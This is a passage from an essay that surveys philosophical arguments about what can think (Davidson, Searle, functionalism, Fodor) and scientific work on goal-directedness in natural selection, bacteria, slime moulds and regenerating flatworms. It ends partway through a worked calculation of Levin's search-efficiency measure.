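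Davidson's main argument, developed in *Rational Animals* (1982), is more ambitious. By "thought" he means attitudes such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is the case. Roskies's *Davidson on Believers* reconstructs the argument in three premises.

1. A creature that has any such attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.

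It follows that a creature without language has no thoughts.

Premise 1 is the least controversial. Someone who fears that the ice will break, for example, must have some beliefs about ice. Davidson supported premise 2 with an example about surprise. Suppose a man believes that he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. He is surprised because he realises that his belief was false. Davidson thought that believing something requires this grasp of the difference between how things seem and how they are.

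Premise 3 depends on Davidson's idea of *triangulation*. Two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses, and by comparing these they can locate the object in a shared world. Davidson thought only communication in language could give a creature the idea of a world independent of its own view of it. *Communication and Rational Responsiveness* (2007) identifies this claim, and the claim that thought needs such an idea, as the controversial steps.

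Roskies argues that no single meaning of "the concept of belief" makes premises 2 and 3 both true. One possible meaning is the ability to understand that someone else's belief is false. On many versions of the standard test, children lack this ability until they are about four. But a two-year-old who says "I want the green monkey!" clearly wants something, so premise 2 is false with this meaning. Other experiments suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If so, premise 3 is false instead.

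Suppose, then, that having the concept of belief is only being able to notice that the world differs from what one expected. In an experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn, five-month-old infants saw two toys go behind a screen, one after the other. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. They seem to have been surprised, although they had no language.

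Davidson could reply that an infant may look longer at something unexpected without thinking that her expectation was *false*. This fairly challenges the experiment as evidence against premise 3, but it makes premise 2 harder to defend. If the infant's expectation can guide where she looks and turn out to be wrong, it is unclear why she must also have a thought about that expectation before it counts as a belief. Roskies also objects that creatures could triangulate by acting together without speaking, and that they would have to recognise each other as part of the outside world before they could triangulate.

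Couto offers a milder reading, in which Davidson shows only that we could never confirm that a creature without language thinks. This makes Davidson's position easier to defend, but it allows that the dog may have thoughts.

Even the stronger argument does not require a thinker to be human. In *The Second Person*, Davidson says that two speakers could understand each other even if they spoke different languages and could not make the same sounds. They would still have to interpret each other, and in his work on conceptual schemes he argues that there are limits to how different an intelligible thinker could be.

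### Thought without experience

Some philosophers think that a state can be about something only if it is suitably connected to consciousness. Searle defended a version of this view in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). People always think of things in some particular way. A thirsty child who has never heard of H2O can want water without wanting H2O, even though they are the same substance. Searle argued that how things seem to her determines which of the two she wants, and that neither her behaviour nor the facts about her neurons, described without mental terms, can settle this. He concluded that an unconscious state can have content only if it could become conscious.

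The usual reply is that much thought is unconscious. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, and Davidson notes that intentions and beliefs do not require attention or any special feeling. Searle can accept these examples, because the sleeper could wake and think about Paris.

Searle has a harder time explaining processes that can never become conscious. The visual system uses small differences between the images in the two eyes to estimate distance. Nobody can become conscious of these calculations, but they can go wrong, as when a stereoscope makes two flat pictures look like one solid scene. Psychologists explain the illusion by saying that the visual system represents a depth that isn't there. Searle would say that only the resulting experience represents anything and that the rest is mere brain activity. But this gives up a useful explanation to save his theory.

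These examples show that consciousness need not accompany each step of thinking, but because they come from conscious people, they cannot show that a being with no experience could think. The demand for definite content may also be too strict, since Dennett's example of Ella and her dinner suggests that even human beliefs are sometimes indefinite.

### Octopuses, Martians and functional roles

*Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is defined by what typically causes it and how it affects behaviour and other mental states. For example, the belief that it is raining is a state that seeing rain tends to cause and that leads someone who wants to stay dry to pick up an umbrella. Functionalism goes beyond behaviourism because it also requires inner states to affect one another in the right ways. Block's lookup table would fail this requirement if it had no states that played the roles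 of beliefs and desires.

The main argument for functionalism is *multiple realisability*, the idea that different physical systems can have the same kind of mental state. In *Psychological Predicates* (1967), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam considered the rival view that pain is a particular physical state of the brain. If that were true, a mammal, an octopus and a being from another planet would all have to share that physical state if they could feel pain. Putnam thought this very unlikely, whereas they could easily share a state that plays the same role. Each particular pain could still be a physical event, because a kind of state can be distinguished from its particular instances, as Block and Fodor did in 1972.

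David Lewis tested the idea on two imaginary cases in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980). His Martian has a hydraulic mind. Pinching its skin inflates small cavities in its feet, which makes it groan and try to stop the pinching. Lewis thought the Martian was clearly in pain. His madman has the same bodily state as other people in pain, but in him it results from exercise on an empty stomach, turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers. Lewis thought the madman was in pain too, because his state plays the role of pain in *most* humans. Whether an individual is in pain therefore depends on which population one compares it with. Lewis suggested that one reason to use humans for the comparison is that the concept of pain is ours. This reintroduces a human standard, although he weighed it against reasons to use the individual's own kind.

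Block objects that theories of mind tend to be either too narrow ("chauvinist") or too permissive ("liberal"). A theory that requires human nerve cells excludes the Martian. Functionalism includes the Martian but may also include a body run by tiny people whose rule-following copies the causal structure of someone's mind. Block doubts that such a "homunculi-head" would have a mind. Functionalists can answer that if a close friend turned out to be one, we would have no reason to deny the friend's intelligence. Block thinks his lookup table undermines this answer, because it shows that inner differences can matter even when behaviour is the same. But the table lacks a structure that the homunculi-head has, so a functionalist can consistently reject the table and accept the homunculi-head.

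In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block also argued that functionalism has trouble specifying a mind's inputs and outputs. A theory that describes them as human nerve signals or arm and leg movements excludes beings with different bodies. But if it describes them only abstractly, a country's economy might count as having a mind if someone rich enough arranged its payments in the right pattern.

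By this standard, requiring human nerve cells or human-like conversation amounts to requiring human likeness. Requiring the possibility of error, the right processing or Searle's unspecified causal powers demands more than pursuing a goal, but not human likeness. The same is true of Davidson's requirement of language, although humans may be the only animals that meet it. Requiring consciousness doesn't demand human likeness either, but people rely on likeness when they try to detect consciousness. Searle says that we credit apes and dogs with mental states partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours. We would not have this kind of evidence for a mind made of water pipes.

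Under functionalism, whether a being thinks depends on how many details of human psychology the roles that define mental states include. If a belief must be a state that people can forget when distracted or cling to out of pride, a being that never does either has no beliefs. A theory that requires only that a belief guide action and be capable of being wrong would include that being, and might include some insects.

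## Natural selection as a designer without foresight

Natural selection has no programmer, so critics of the wide view cannot say that its goal is really the programmer's, as they always can with a card-sorting program. Living things differ from one another, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of these affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Over billions of years this produced eyes, wings and the human brain, although the process has no body, makes no plans and feels nothing. Biologists can calculate roughly how fast it works, which nobody can do for a human inventor.

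### Fox, rabbit and retina

In *An Alien God* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that living things do not look like the work of a single designer. A fox's jaws seem built to tear rabbits, and a rabbit's legs seem built to escape foxes. Nobody designs a toaster oven with one part to bring electricity to the coils and another to keep it out. If foxes and rabbits had designers, there must have been at least two, working against each other. Yudkowsky's explanation is that there is no single "evolution". Fox genes become more or less common among foxes and rabbit genes among rabbits, and nothing coordinates the two processes.

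The light-sensitive cells in the human retina are at the back. The nerves come out at the front and have to pass back through the retina to reach the brain, which leaves a blind spot. Octopuses have no blind spot because their nerves leave from behind. An engineer could fix the human eye by changing the cells and the wiring together, but no single mutation does both. An animal with half of the change would be blind and leave few offspring, even if its descendants would have seen better. The human arrangement may not be as bad as it looks, though it still leaves a blind spot. *Müller Cells Are Living Optical Fibers in the Vertebrate Retina* (Franze et al., 2007) describes cells that guide light through the layers in front of the light-sensitive cells.

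The third kind of evidence is needless suffering. Some wasps paralyse caterpillars so that their larvae can eat them alive, and old elephants starve when their last teeth wear out. An anaesthetic in the wasp's sting would do the wasp almost no harm, and a quick death would not reduce the number of calves an old elephant leaves. But selection favours neither change, because neither would make the genes responsible for it more common. Yudkowsky points out that there is nobody a person could ask to spare the elephants.

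Natural selection can explain only designs that helped to spread the genes behind them. A rattlesnake's rattle, for example, may have spread because animals that heard it did not step on the snake. It cannot have evolved to protect hikers, because a gene does not become more common among rattlesnakes by helping hikers.

Yudkowsky concludes that the maker of living things has no mind or body. He still thinks theologians who inferred a designer were closer to the truth than people who believed mice arose spontaneously from straw and dirty shirts. Natural selection acts on random mutations, but not at random.

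### How fast selection works

Suppose a new mutation gives its carriers 3% more children, on average, than other members of the population. Biologists write this advantage as *s* = 0.03. The mutation will probably disappear anyway, because its first carrier may die young or happen not to pass it on. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky gives the standard formula for the chance that it spreads to everyone:

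Chance of spreading ≈ 2s = 2 × 0.03 = 6%

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane published the result in 1927, and one can derive it in three steps.

1. Assume that each copy of the mutation leaves a random number of copies in the next generation, following a Poisson distribution (the usual one for counting independent chance events) with an average of 1 + s.
2. Let π be the chance that the descendants of one copy never die out. They die out only if the line of every copy it leaves dies out, which has a probability of e^(−(1+s)π). Therefore 1 − π = e^(−(1+s)π).
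3. If s and π are small, the right-hand side is roughly 1 − π − sπ + π²/2. Taking 1 − π from both sides leaves sπ = π²/2, so π = 2s.

The formula works only for a small advantage in a large population. For a mutation that doubles the number of children, it gives an impossible probability of 200%. A comment on *[SEQ RERUN] Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a repost of the essay, gives a more precise version, (1 − e^(−2s)) ÷ (1 − e^(−4Ns)), where N is the population size. For a 3% advantage in a large population, this gives 5.8%.

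A mutation with no effect has only a 1 in 2N chance of spreading through a whole population of N animals, because each animal carries two copies of the gene. In a population of 100,000, that is 1 in 200,000. A 3% advantage raises the chance to 6%, which is about 12,000 times as high.

A second formula gives the time that a successful mutation takes to spread:

Generations ≈ 2 ln(N) ÷ s = 2 × 11.513 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 768

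When a mutation with advantage s spreads through a population of size N, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s, or about e^s, in each generation. The ratio starts at about 1 to N, when there is one carrier, and ends at about N to 1, when there is one non-carrier left, so it has to grow by a factor of N². Setting e^(st) equal to N² gives a spreading time of t = 2 ln(N) ÷ s generations. The calculation assumes that the advantage and the population size stay constant, that the population mixes freely, and that the mutation isn't lost by chance while it is still rare.

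For a species with 25-year generations, 768 generations is about 19,000 years. A larger population makes surprisingly little difference, since a population of 500,000 needs only 875 generations. Yudkowsky compares the process to Henry Ford having to build one car, sell it, buy the parts for 1.01 cars, and so on up to a million cars, with no investors and no competitors copying him.

Waiting for the mutation can take even longer. In Yudkowsky's example of a population of a million, a particular mutation turns up about once in a hundred generations. If each occurrence has a 6% chance of success, the first success takes about 17 occurrences, or 1,700 generations, on average.

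Designs with several parts evolve even more slowly. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also have gene A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. Once everyone has A, the chance rises to 10%. Complex organs therefore tend to evolve one useful step at a time, whereas a programmer can spend an afternoon writing a hundred parts that are useless until the last one is in place.

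The amount of information selection can put into a genome is also limited. When a new version of a gene replaces an old one, carriers of the old version have to die more often or leave fewer young. The principle is the same in both cases, according to a review essay in Inference, and a population can bear only limited losses at once. The geneticist Motoo Kimura (1961) expressed this limit in bits in *Natural Selection as the Process of Accumulating Genetic Information in Adaptive Evolution*. If a gene starts as one copy in 100,000 and becomes universal, the gain is log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, by the same reasoning as for optimisation power. From an estimate of the losses a population can bear, Kimura calculated that selection adds about 0.3 bits per generation. Over the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when most of the main animal groups appeared, that adds up to roughly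 100 million bits, or 12 megabytes.

Kimura's estimate is for a particular kind of selection, and other assumptions allow a much higher figure. *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (MacKay, 2003) models a population that doubles each generation and then loses its less fit half. Without sex, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. With sex, the gain can approach the square root of the genome's size in bits, because mixing the parents' genes brings good mutations together and lets selection remove many bad ones at once. For a genome of 100 million bits, that would be about 10,000 bits per generation if each site contributes to fitness independently.

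### The beetles that ate their young

All these calculations can be done without asking what natural selection is trying to achieve, and asking can even lead to bad predictions. In the early 1960s the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards and others proposed that animals limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their food. They argued that groups that bred without restraint would starve, leaving empty territory for more restrained groups to colonise. This is *group selection*, in which some groups outlast or outgrow others because of their members' traits.

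*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, explains why it rarely works like that. If some foxes have fewer cubs, the rabbits they leave uneaten go to any fox nearby, including the cubs of foxes that did not hold back. Restraint can spread only if the number of cubs a fox forgoes, divided by the number of extra cubs its neighbours raise as a result, is less than the fox's average relatedness to those neighbours. If a fox has one fewer cub and its neighbours raise four more, that relatedness must be above a quarter.

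Yudkowsky cites a simulation in which altruism reduces an animal's fitness by 3%, but groups made up only of altruists are twice as fit as wholly selfish ones. Each group has 25 members, and migrants fill a fifth of the places left by deaths. Under these conditions, altruists and selfish animals both persist. If the groups have 50 members, or if altruism reduces fitness by 6%, the altruists die out.

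For *Group Selections among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium* (1976), the biologist Michael Wade kept colonies of flour beetles in the laboratory, starting each with 16 adults. Every 37 days he counted the adults and founded new colonies. In one treatment he took the founders from the largest colonies, and in another from the smallest. In a control treatment every colony founded one new colony, so selection acted only among individual beetles.

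Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) report in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* that after nine rounds, colonies in the first treatment averaged 178 adults and those in the second only 20. The control colonies had fallen from over 200 to about 50. The large colonies had therefore grown little, if at all, and choosing them had mainly prevented a decline that selection among individuals would otherwise have caused.

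The small colonies had become small partly because their beetles were more cannibalistic, not through peaceful restraint. Yudkowsky describes adults eating eggs and larvae. He thinks the result is obvious in hindsight, and that biologists missed it because they started from an outcome they found beautiful and then looked for reasons why nature would produce it. He mentions only cannibalism, but Wade also found changes in fertility, development time and body weight.

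A reader objected in *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?* that the beetles are evidence *for* group selection, because the colonies did stay small, and if that saves the food supply, it doesn't matter how they did it. The reader is right about group selection. Goodnight (2005) reports in *Multilevel selection* that every laboratory study he listed found a significant response to it, usually larger than classical models predicted. One reason is that experimenters often keep the selected groups intact, while many early models mixed all individuals together between rounds of selection.

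The biologist David Sloan Wilson describes another case in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 14*. The animal breeder William Muir tried to raise egg production in caged hens. When he bred from the best layer in each cage, production fell, because the best layers were bullies that kept their cagemates from laying. When he bred from all the hens in the best cages, production rose by 160% in six generations.

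Conditions in the wild are usually less favourable to group selection. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists small groups of close relatives, few migrants, and no survivors from failed groups as conditions that help. Most biologists consider this combination too rare for group selection to explain much cooperation. Wade also selected colonies for their size, not for conserving food, so he did not test Wynne-Edwards's theory directly. His beetles do show, however, that selecting for an outcome does not select for the method a human would have used to achieve it.

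This matters for Dennett's intentional stance. Someone who treats nature as an agent that wants foxes and rabbits to live in balance will wrongly predict restraint, but they have a good chance of thinking of cannibalism if they ask instead which beetles would leave the most descendants under Wade's rules.

### Does selection have a purpose?

In 2010 Yudkowsky discussed the question in a recorded conversation with the journalist Robert Wright, who had argued in *Nonzero* (2000) that the history of life has a direction and might have a purpose. Yudkowsky objected that evolution is too divided against itself to be pursuing a goal. Wright responded to the claim that nothing like a plan to produce intelligent life existed at the start by asking how anyone could know.

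Readers of the argument meant different things by "purpose". One imagined that our universe is a computer program somebody wrote to solve a problem through evolution. Another replied that evolution would then serve a purpose but still would not be *acting* purposefully. This is Jonas's distinction between serving a purpose and having one. Wright's question is about what purpose evolution might serve, and studying animals such as foxes and rabbits is unlikely to answer it.

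Another reader held that purpose exists only in the observer's mind, because human brains evolved to see it. The reply was that a scientific definition should let Martian scientists reach the same conclusions as we do. They could do so using the definition of goal-directedness used so far. A useful gene tends to spread whether it starts in 1% or 20% of the population, and it tends to recover if a bad winter sets it back. On a larger scale, octopuses and vertebrates evolved eyes with a lens and a retina from very different starting points.

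Talk of goals passes the length test for natural selection because it makes the description much shorter. To predict that a desert mouse's kidneys save water, a biologist can ask what would help a mouse to survive in a desert. Otherwise she would have to follow every mutation, birth and death. The rule "genes that help their carriers to reproduce become more common" mentions no goal, but it does not tell her what the mouse will look like, so it cannot replace talk of goals as "it stays where it is" does for the lectern.

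However, this goal belongs to no single agent. *Levels of Selection* (Sinervo, 1997) describes a gene variant in mice called the t-allele. A male with one copy passes it on in 85–95% of his sperm instead of the expected half, so it spreads quickly. Males with two copies are sterile, which limits its spread. The biologist Richard Lewontin calculated that these two effects should balance when the t-allele makes up 70% of the copies of the gene, but in real populations the figure was 36%. Sinervo attributes the gap to mice living in small groups with about two males each. If both are sterile, the group dies out, along with its t-alleles. Selection among genes therefore makes the t-allele more common, while selection among individuals and among groups makes it less common, and none of the three would produce the 36% figure on its own.

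Selection can also produce cycles. Sinervo and Lively (1996), in *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game and the Evolution of Alternative Male Strategies*, studied lizards whose males have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive and take territory from blue ones. Yellow males resemble females and sneak into the large territories of orange males to mate. Blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males out. When one colour is common, the colour that beats it does well and becomes common, and after several years the population returns to its original mix of colours.

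This is a serious problem for optimisation power, because the measure needs a ranking of outcomes and here every colour ranks above one rival and below the other. It is less serious for purpose, because someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea still wants something each time she chooses, even though her preferences are muddled.

A more basic objection is that selection contains no representation of a goal. A thermostat's dial represents the temperature it is set to reach, but nothing in a population of lizards represents future lizards. If purpose requires such a representation, selection has no purpose. The wide view's weakest claim doesn't require one, and it is the only one of the three claims that selection seems to meet. Selection is a poor candidate for intelligence because, although it has solved an enormous range of problems, including some in flight, vision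 and chemistry, it is inefficient, at 768 generations per small improvement.

### Fodor on what selection selects for

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that natural selection favours traits *for* anything. In *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings* (2007), and with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), he used the example of polar bears, which are white and also match their surroundings. These two traits go together in the Arctic, so the same bears survive whichever trait matters. A breeder could have only one of the traits in mind, but natural selection has no mind, and Fodor thought that no law of nature would single out one trait either. He therefore saw nothing that could make it true that selection favoured one over the other.

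The usual reply uses a toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober described in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). Balls fall through a series of sieves with smaller and smaller holes. The smallest balls all happen to be green, so only green balls reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because their size lets them through. Ned Block and the philosopher Philip Kitcher also appealed to causes in *Misunderstanding Darwin* (2010). If a bear catches more seals because they fail to see it against the snow, then matching the snow helped the bear, and white fur would not have helped it on dark rock.

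Fodor answered that selection responds only to what actually happens, not to imagined bears living on dark rock. But the sieve lets small balls through because of their size, whether or not there are any large green balls. Imagining such cases is only our way of finding out that size is the cause.

The reply is convincing for polar bears. It works less well when the two descriptions refer to stages of one causal chain, as with the bacterium whose magnet follows the field and thereby leads it to safe water. There may be no single answer to what such a trait is for. This is a reason to be cautious about some functions, but we can still keep the idea of selection for a trait.

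### Evolution as a kind of learning

In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, the biologists Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry (2016) argue that a lineage can get better at evolving, which is different from animals learning during their lives. This challenges the usual implication of calling selection blind, that it learns nothing about where to look for improvements.

The basic arithmetic of selection resembles learning. A gene's share of the next generation is its present share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the population's average fitness. If 10% of a population carries a gene with a 3% advantage, the next share is 0.1 × 1.03 ÷ 1.003, or about 10.3%. Bayes' rule has the same form, with the probability of a hypothesis in place of the gene's share and the hypothesis's fit with the evidence in place of fitness. But almost any process of weighting and rescaling has this form, so the resemblance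 alone is weak evidence that selection learns.

Watson and Szathmáry's stronger argument is about how genes switch one another on and off as an embryo grows. Suppose that in one lineage the successful animals have always had front and hind legs of matching length. Selection will favour links between genes that make the two pairs grow together. A single mutation can then lengthen all four legs, where before it might have lengthened only one pair. Mutations are as random as before, but their effects on the body are less random because the links reflect what worked in the past.

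Networks in the brain form associations in a similar way, by strengthening connections between cells that are active together. In *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"* (2014), Watson and colleagues showed that the two processes can be mathematically equivalent. In their simulations, gene networks that evolved under changing conditions stored several body patterns that selection had favoured earlier, and could rebuild a whole pattern from a damaged part. Some also generalised, as a good learner would, by producing new combinations of features that had been useful separately.

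These are simulations, and how much of this happens in real lineages is an open question. A learned bias also helps only while new conditions resemble old ones. The human taste for fat and sugar is a simpler example of the same risk, since it suited ancestors who were often short of calories but leads people to overeat where food is plentiful.

The argument weakens the contrast between blind selection and human foresight, since people also have only past events to go by. But an engineer can reject a bad eye design on paper, while a lineage, however well it has learned, has to grow an animal with that eye to test it.

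## Problem solving by cells and bodies without brains

Natural selection adapts a lineage over many generations, but a single organism can adjust to new conditions during its own life. Biologists usually credit this ability to nervous systems, but researchers in *basal cognition* argue that memory, decision-making and the pursuit of goals evolved long before neurons, and that single cells and body tissues still have them.

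### Before neurons

In *Reframing cognition* (2021), Pamela Lyon, Fred Keijzer, Detlev Arendt and Michael Levin divide cognition into a "toolkit" of capacities, including perception, memory, learning, decision-making and *valence* (treating some things as good and others as bad). They propose that researchers look for each capacity in the simplest organism that seems to have it, find out how it works there, and then test whether the same principles hold in more complex organisms.

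Baluška and Levin (2016) point out in *On Having No Head* that ion channels, neurotransmitters and direct electrical connections between cells are all older than nervous systems. They think neurons mainly made existing kinds of signalling faster. Even a single cell can need fast signals. According to Lyon and Cheng (2023) in *Basal cognition*, a chemical would take about 40 seconds to diffuse from one end of the single-celled pond organism *Paramecium* to the other, far too slow to coordinate its movements.

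However, the age of a molecule doesn't show what it first did. Modern bacteria are not our ancestors, and they have been evolving for as long as we have. If bacteria and animals both have some kind of memory, they may have inherited it from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* urges researchers to work out which happened in each case.

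Lyon and Cheng define cognition as all the processes involved in acquiring, storing and using information from the environment, and conclude that all life engages in it. The definition is so broad that this conclusion follows almost automatically. Experiments can answer the more interesting question of what particular organisms can do.

### How a bacterium finds food

In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single *E. coli* bacteria with a tracking microscope. A bacterium swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, and swims off in a new, largely random direction. When it is swimming towards a higher concentration of an attractive chemical, it tumbles less often. Runs in that direction therefore last longer than others, and the bacterium gradually moves towards the source.

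To do this, the bacterium has to detect that the concentration is rising. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland tested how, also in 1972, by suddenly mixing *Salmonella* bacteria into a solution with more of an attractant. The new concentration was the same everywhere, yet the bacteria swam smoothly, as if they were heading up a gradient. After a sudden drop in concentration, they tumbled more. In both cases their swimming gradually returned to normal. The bacteria must have been comparing the present concentration with an earlier one, not the concentrations at the two ends of their bodies.

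Later experiments showed that *E. coli* compares roughly the last second with the three seconds before it. Enzymes add chemical tags to the cell's receptors or remove them. This takes time, so the number of tags reflects the concentration a few seconds earlier. Lyon and Cheng call this a short-term memory. It fits Baluška and Levin's definition of memory as a change in internal structure that depends on experience and alters later responses to a stimulus.

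This is good evidence of memory in that sense, but not of a general ability to solve problems. *Cell consciousness*, a critique, notes that many bacterial responses use a simple relay, in which one protein detects a change and another adjusts the activity of genes. Most of these pathways work independently, with no common process that weighs them against each other.

### The slime mould's maze and bridge

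*Physarum polycephalum* is a yellow slime mould that lives on the forest floor. It is a single cell with millions of nuclei and can spread over 900 square centimetres. In *Intelligence* (2000), Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let the mould fill every corridor of a small maze and put food at two points. The mould withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes until a single tube connected the two points by the shortest path.

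Unlike a mouse, which has to explore a maze one corridor at a time, the slime mould started in every corridor and only had to withdraw from most of them. Each part of it pulses, pushing fluid back and forth. Its tubes thicken when they carry more fluid and shrink when they carry less, which favours short routes between the food sources. Nakagaki's group suggested in *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001) that interactions between such rhythmic pulses might explain the result. Nakagaki and Yamada add in *Morphogenesis of tube network in true slime mold* that waves in a purely chemical reaction may also be able to navigate a maze.

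A simple mechanism can still solve a problem, since brains have mechanisms too. But the maze had only four possible routes, so finding the shortest is only two bits of optimisation power. *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes a harder maze with over 32,000 routes, in which the slime mould often built longer connections than it needed. When the experimenters then changed the maze, the slime mould often withdrew completely and flowed back in, and this time it always found a shortest path.

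The slime mould also makes trade-offs. It avoids bright light, and chooses poor food in the dark over better food in the light unless the better food is at least five times as concentrated. When two options are equally attractive, adding a third, worse option can make it prefer one of the first two, a mistake people also make.

The best-known test of learning in slime moulds uses quinine, a bitter substance they avoid. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* describes the design. Once a day, each slime mould had to cross a bridge of jelly to reach food. The bridge contained quinine for some slime moulds but not for others. At first the quinine slowed them down, but over five days they became less reluctant to cross. This decline in response to a repeated stimulus is called *habituation*. The same happened with caffeine. Slime moulds used to quinine still avoided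 caffeine, and vice versa, so they had not simply become tired or lost their ability to sense chemicals. A 2023 repeat, *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium*, found habituation after four days.

How slime moulds habituate is less certain. In a similar experiment with salt, they absorbed the salt, which then seemed to serve as the memory. A sceptic could argue that they stopped avoiding salt because they already contained it, without having learned anything. Absorption may not be the whole explanation, because the 2023 study found that disrupting the slime mould's network of tubes after training affected the memory. In another study, slime moulds did the opposite of habituating and became more likely to avoid salt after repeated exposure.

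In a less famous experiment that is harder to dismiss, researchers exposed slime moulds to cold, dry air at regular intervals, such as once an hour, and the moulds slowed down each time. After three bouts, they also slowed down when the fourth was due, even though the air had not changed. An internal rhythm that had synchronised with the bouts could explain this. But that rhythm would still be close to a representation, because it would have been wrong about the fourth bout.

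### Flatworms in barium

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow any part of their bodies, including their brains. In a 2019 experiment, Maya Emmons-Bell and colleagues kept them in a weak solution of barium chloride, which blocks the channels that let potassium pass through cell membranes. About 83% of the worms lost their heads within 72 hours. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 they had complete heads that tolerated barium. After 30 days back in fresh water, the worms had lost this tolerance and barium destroyed their heads again within 24 hours, so the tolerance had not come from a permanent genetic change.

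In the new heads, the activity of about 2,700 of 138,026 gene sequences had changed. The worms' ancestors probably never encountered barium at this concentration, and the rest of the body had to respond without a head. How did the cells find a combination of changes that worked?

The same laboratory returned to the question in July 2026. In *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026) explain that the earlier study pooled material from several worms and did not account for changes that occur whenever a worm regrows its head. They examined worms individually and included some that had regrown from tail pieces in plain water. The worms adapted to barium differed from intact, untreated worms in the expression of only 132 of 39,721 genes, while the worms regrown from tails differed in 1,853.

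Ten of the 12 adapted worms had similar patterns of gene activity. The other two seemed to share a second pattern, though two worms are too few to be sure. If each worm had searched for its own solution, one might expect more variety. Perhaps planarians already have a response to disturbances of this kind, shaped mostly by natural selection long ago, and it happens to work against barium. Alternatively, the cells may search and nearly always reach the same solution. Measuring a worm's gene activity kills it, so nobody can follow one worm as it adapts to see which explanation is right. Some worms also died in the barium, and the researchers sampled only those that had fully regrown their heads, so the data leave out the failures.

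### Levin's continuum

Levin, whose laboratory ran both flatworm studies, proposed a general framework in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022). He places every system on a continuum of *persuadability*, according to which methods work best for changing its behavior, with no sharp line between real cognition and "just physics". Changing how a clock behaves requires altering its parts. Turning the dial is enough for a thermostat, a dog responds to rewards, and a person may respond to an argument.

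Researchers have to determine a system's place on the continuum by experiment, trying different methods to see which gives the best prediction and control for the least effort and knowledge. Knowing what the system is made of, or whether it evolved or came from a factory, doesn't settle the question. This approach is close to Dennett's intentional stance, but it relies on intervening as well as predicting. It deals well with the example of a lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is, because offering the lectern something better would not make it move.

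A person can have a lot of control over something that has nothing like a mind. Pressing one button on a washing machine starts a long series of actions that the user doesn't need to understand. Levin can put the washing machine low on the continuum, but then easy control alone is weak evidence for a high position. The kind of method that works also matters, and the framework needs independent reasons for ranking rewards above buttons.

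Levin also compares systems by the size of their goals. A system's *cognitive light cone* is the region of space and time over which it can pursue goals. For a bacterium, this region covers its immediate surroundings for a few seconds. The cells that rebuild a worm's head work for weeks towards a shape far larger than any one cell, and a person may work towards a result that will come about in another country after she dies.

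The size of this region is not always obvious. A thermostat that keeps a whole cathedral warm would seem to have a larger region than a mouse. Levin could reply that the thermostat's goal concerns only the temperature at its sensor. But someone could then object that each cell in the worm responds only to signals from its neighbours, and that no cell has the goal of building a head. Levin attributes that goal to the group of cells, because the group corrects deviations from the finished shape and stops when it reaches that shape.

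### Orders of magnitude better than chance

Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, published in November 2025, try to replace arguments about what counts as cognition with a number. They describe a problem by the possible states, the moves between them, the moves that are physically impossible, a way of ranking states, and how far ahead the system can look. Then they compare the organism with a random walk through the same space:

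K = log₁₀(cost of a random walk ÷ cost to the organism)

K, the *search efficiency*, is 0 for an organism that does no better than chance, 1 for one that is ten times as efficient as chance, and 2 for one that is a hundred times as efficient. One unit of K equals about 3.3 bits. Unlike optimisation power, K takes into account the resources a search uses, but it depends just as much on the baseline.

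Their first case is an amoeba, *Dictyostelium*, that follows a chemical signal to food ten cell lengths away, or 100 micrometres (μm).

1. Without a signal, these cells spread out at 30 to 40 μm² per minute. Dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives 10,000 ÷ 40 = 250 minutes to 10,000 ÷ 30 = 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds.
2. With a signal, Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that the trip takes 100 seconds.
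3. The amoeba is therefore 150 to 200 times as efficient as a random walk, and K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

The estimate of 100 seconds seems too short. The paper also reports that the amoeba pushes out a bulge about 3 μm long every 15 seconds. If each bulge moved the cell forward by its full length, the trip would take 500 seconds and K would be about 1.5. But the random-walk formula gives roughly the time to wander 100 μm in *any* direction. Finding a particular patch of food by chance would take longer, which would raise K.

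The second case is the worm in barium.

1. Suppose that tolerating barium requires the right change in just ten of the 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700.
2. A worm fragment has about 100,000 stem cells. If each cell tried one combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds.
3. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds.
4. The ratio is about 2 × 10²¹, so K is about 21.

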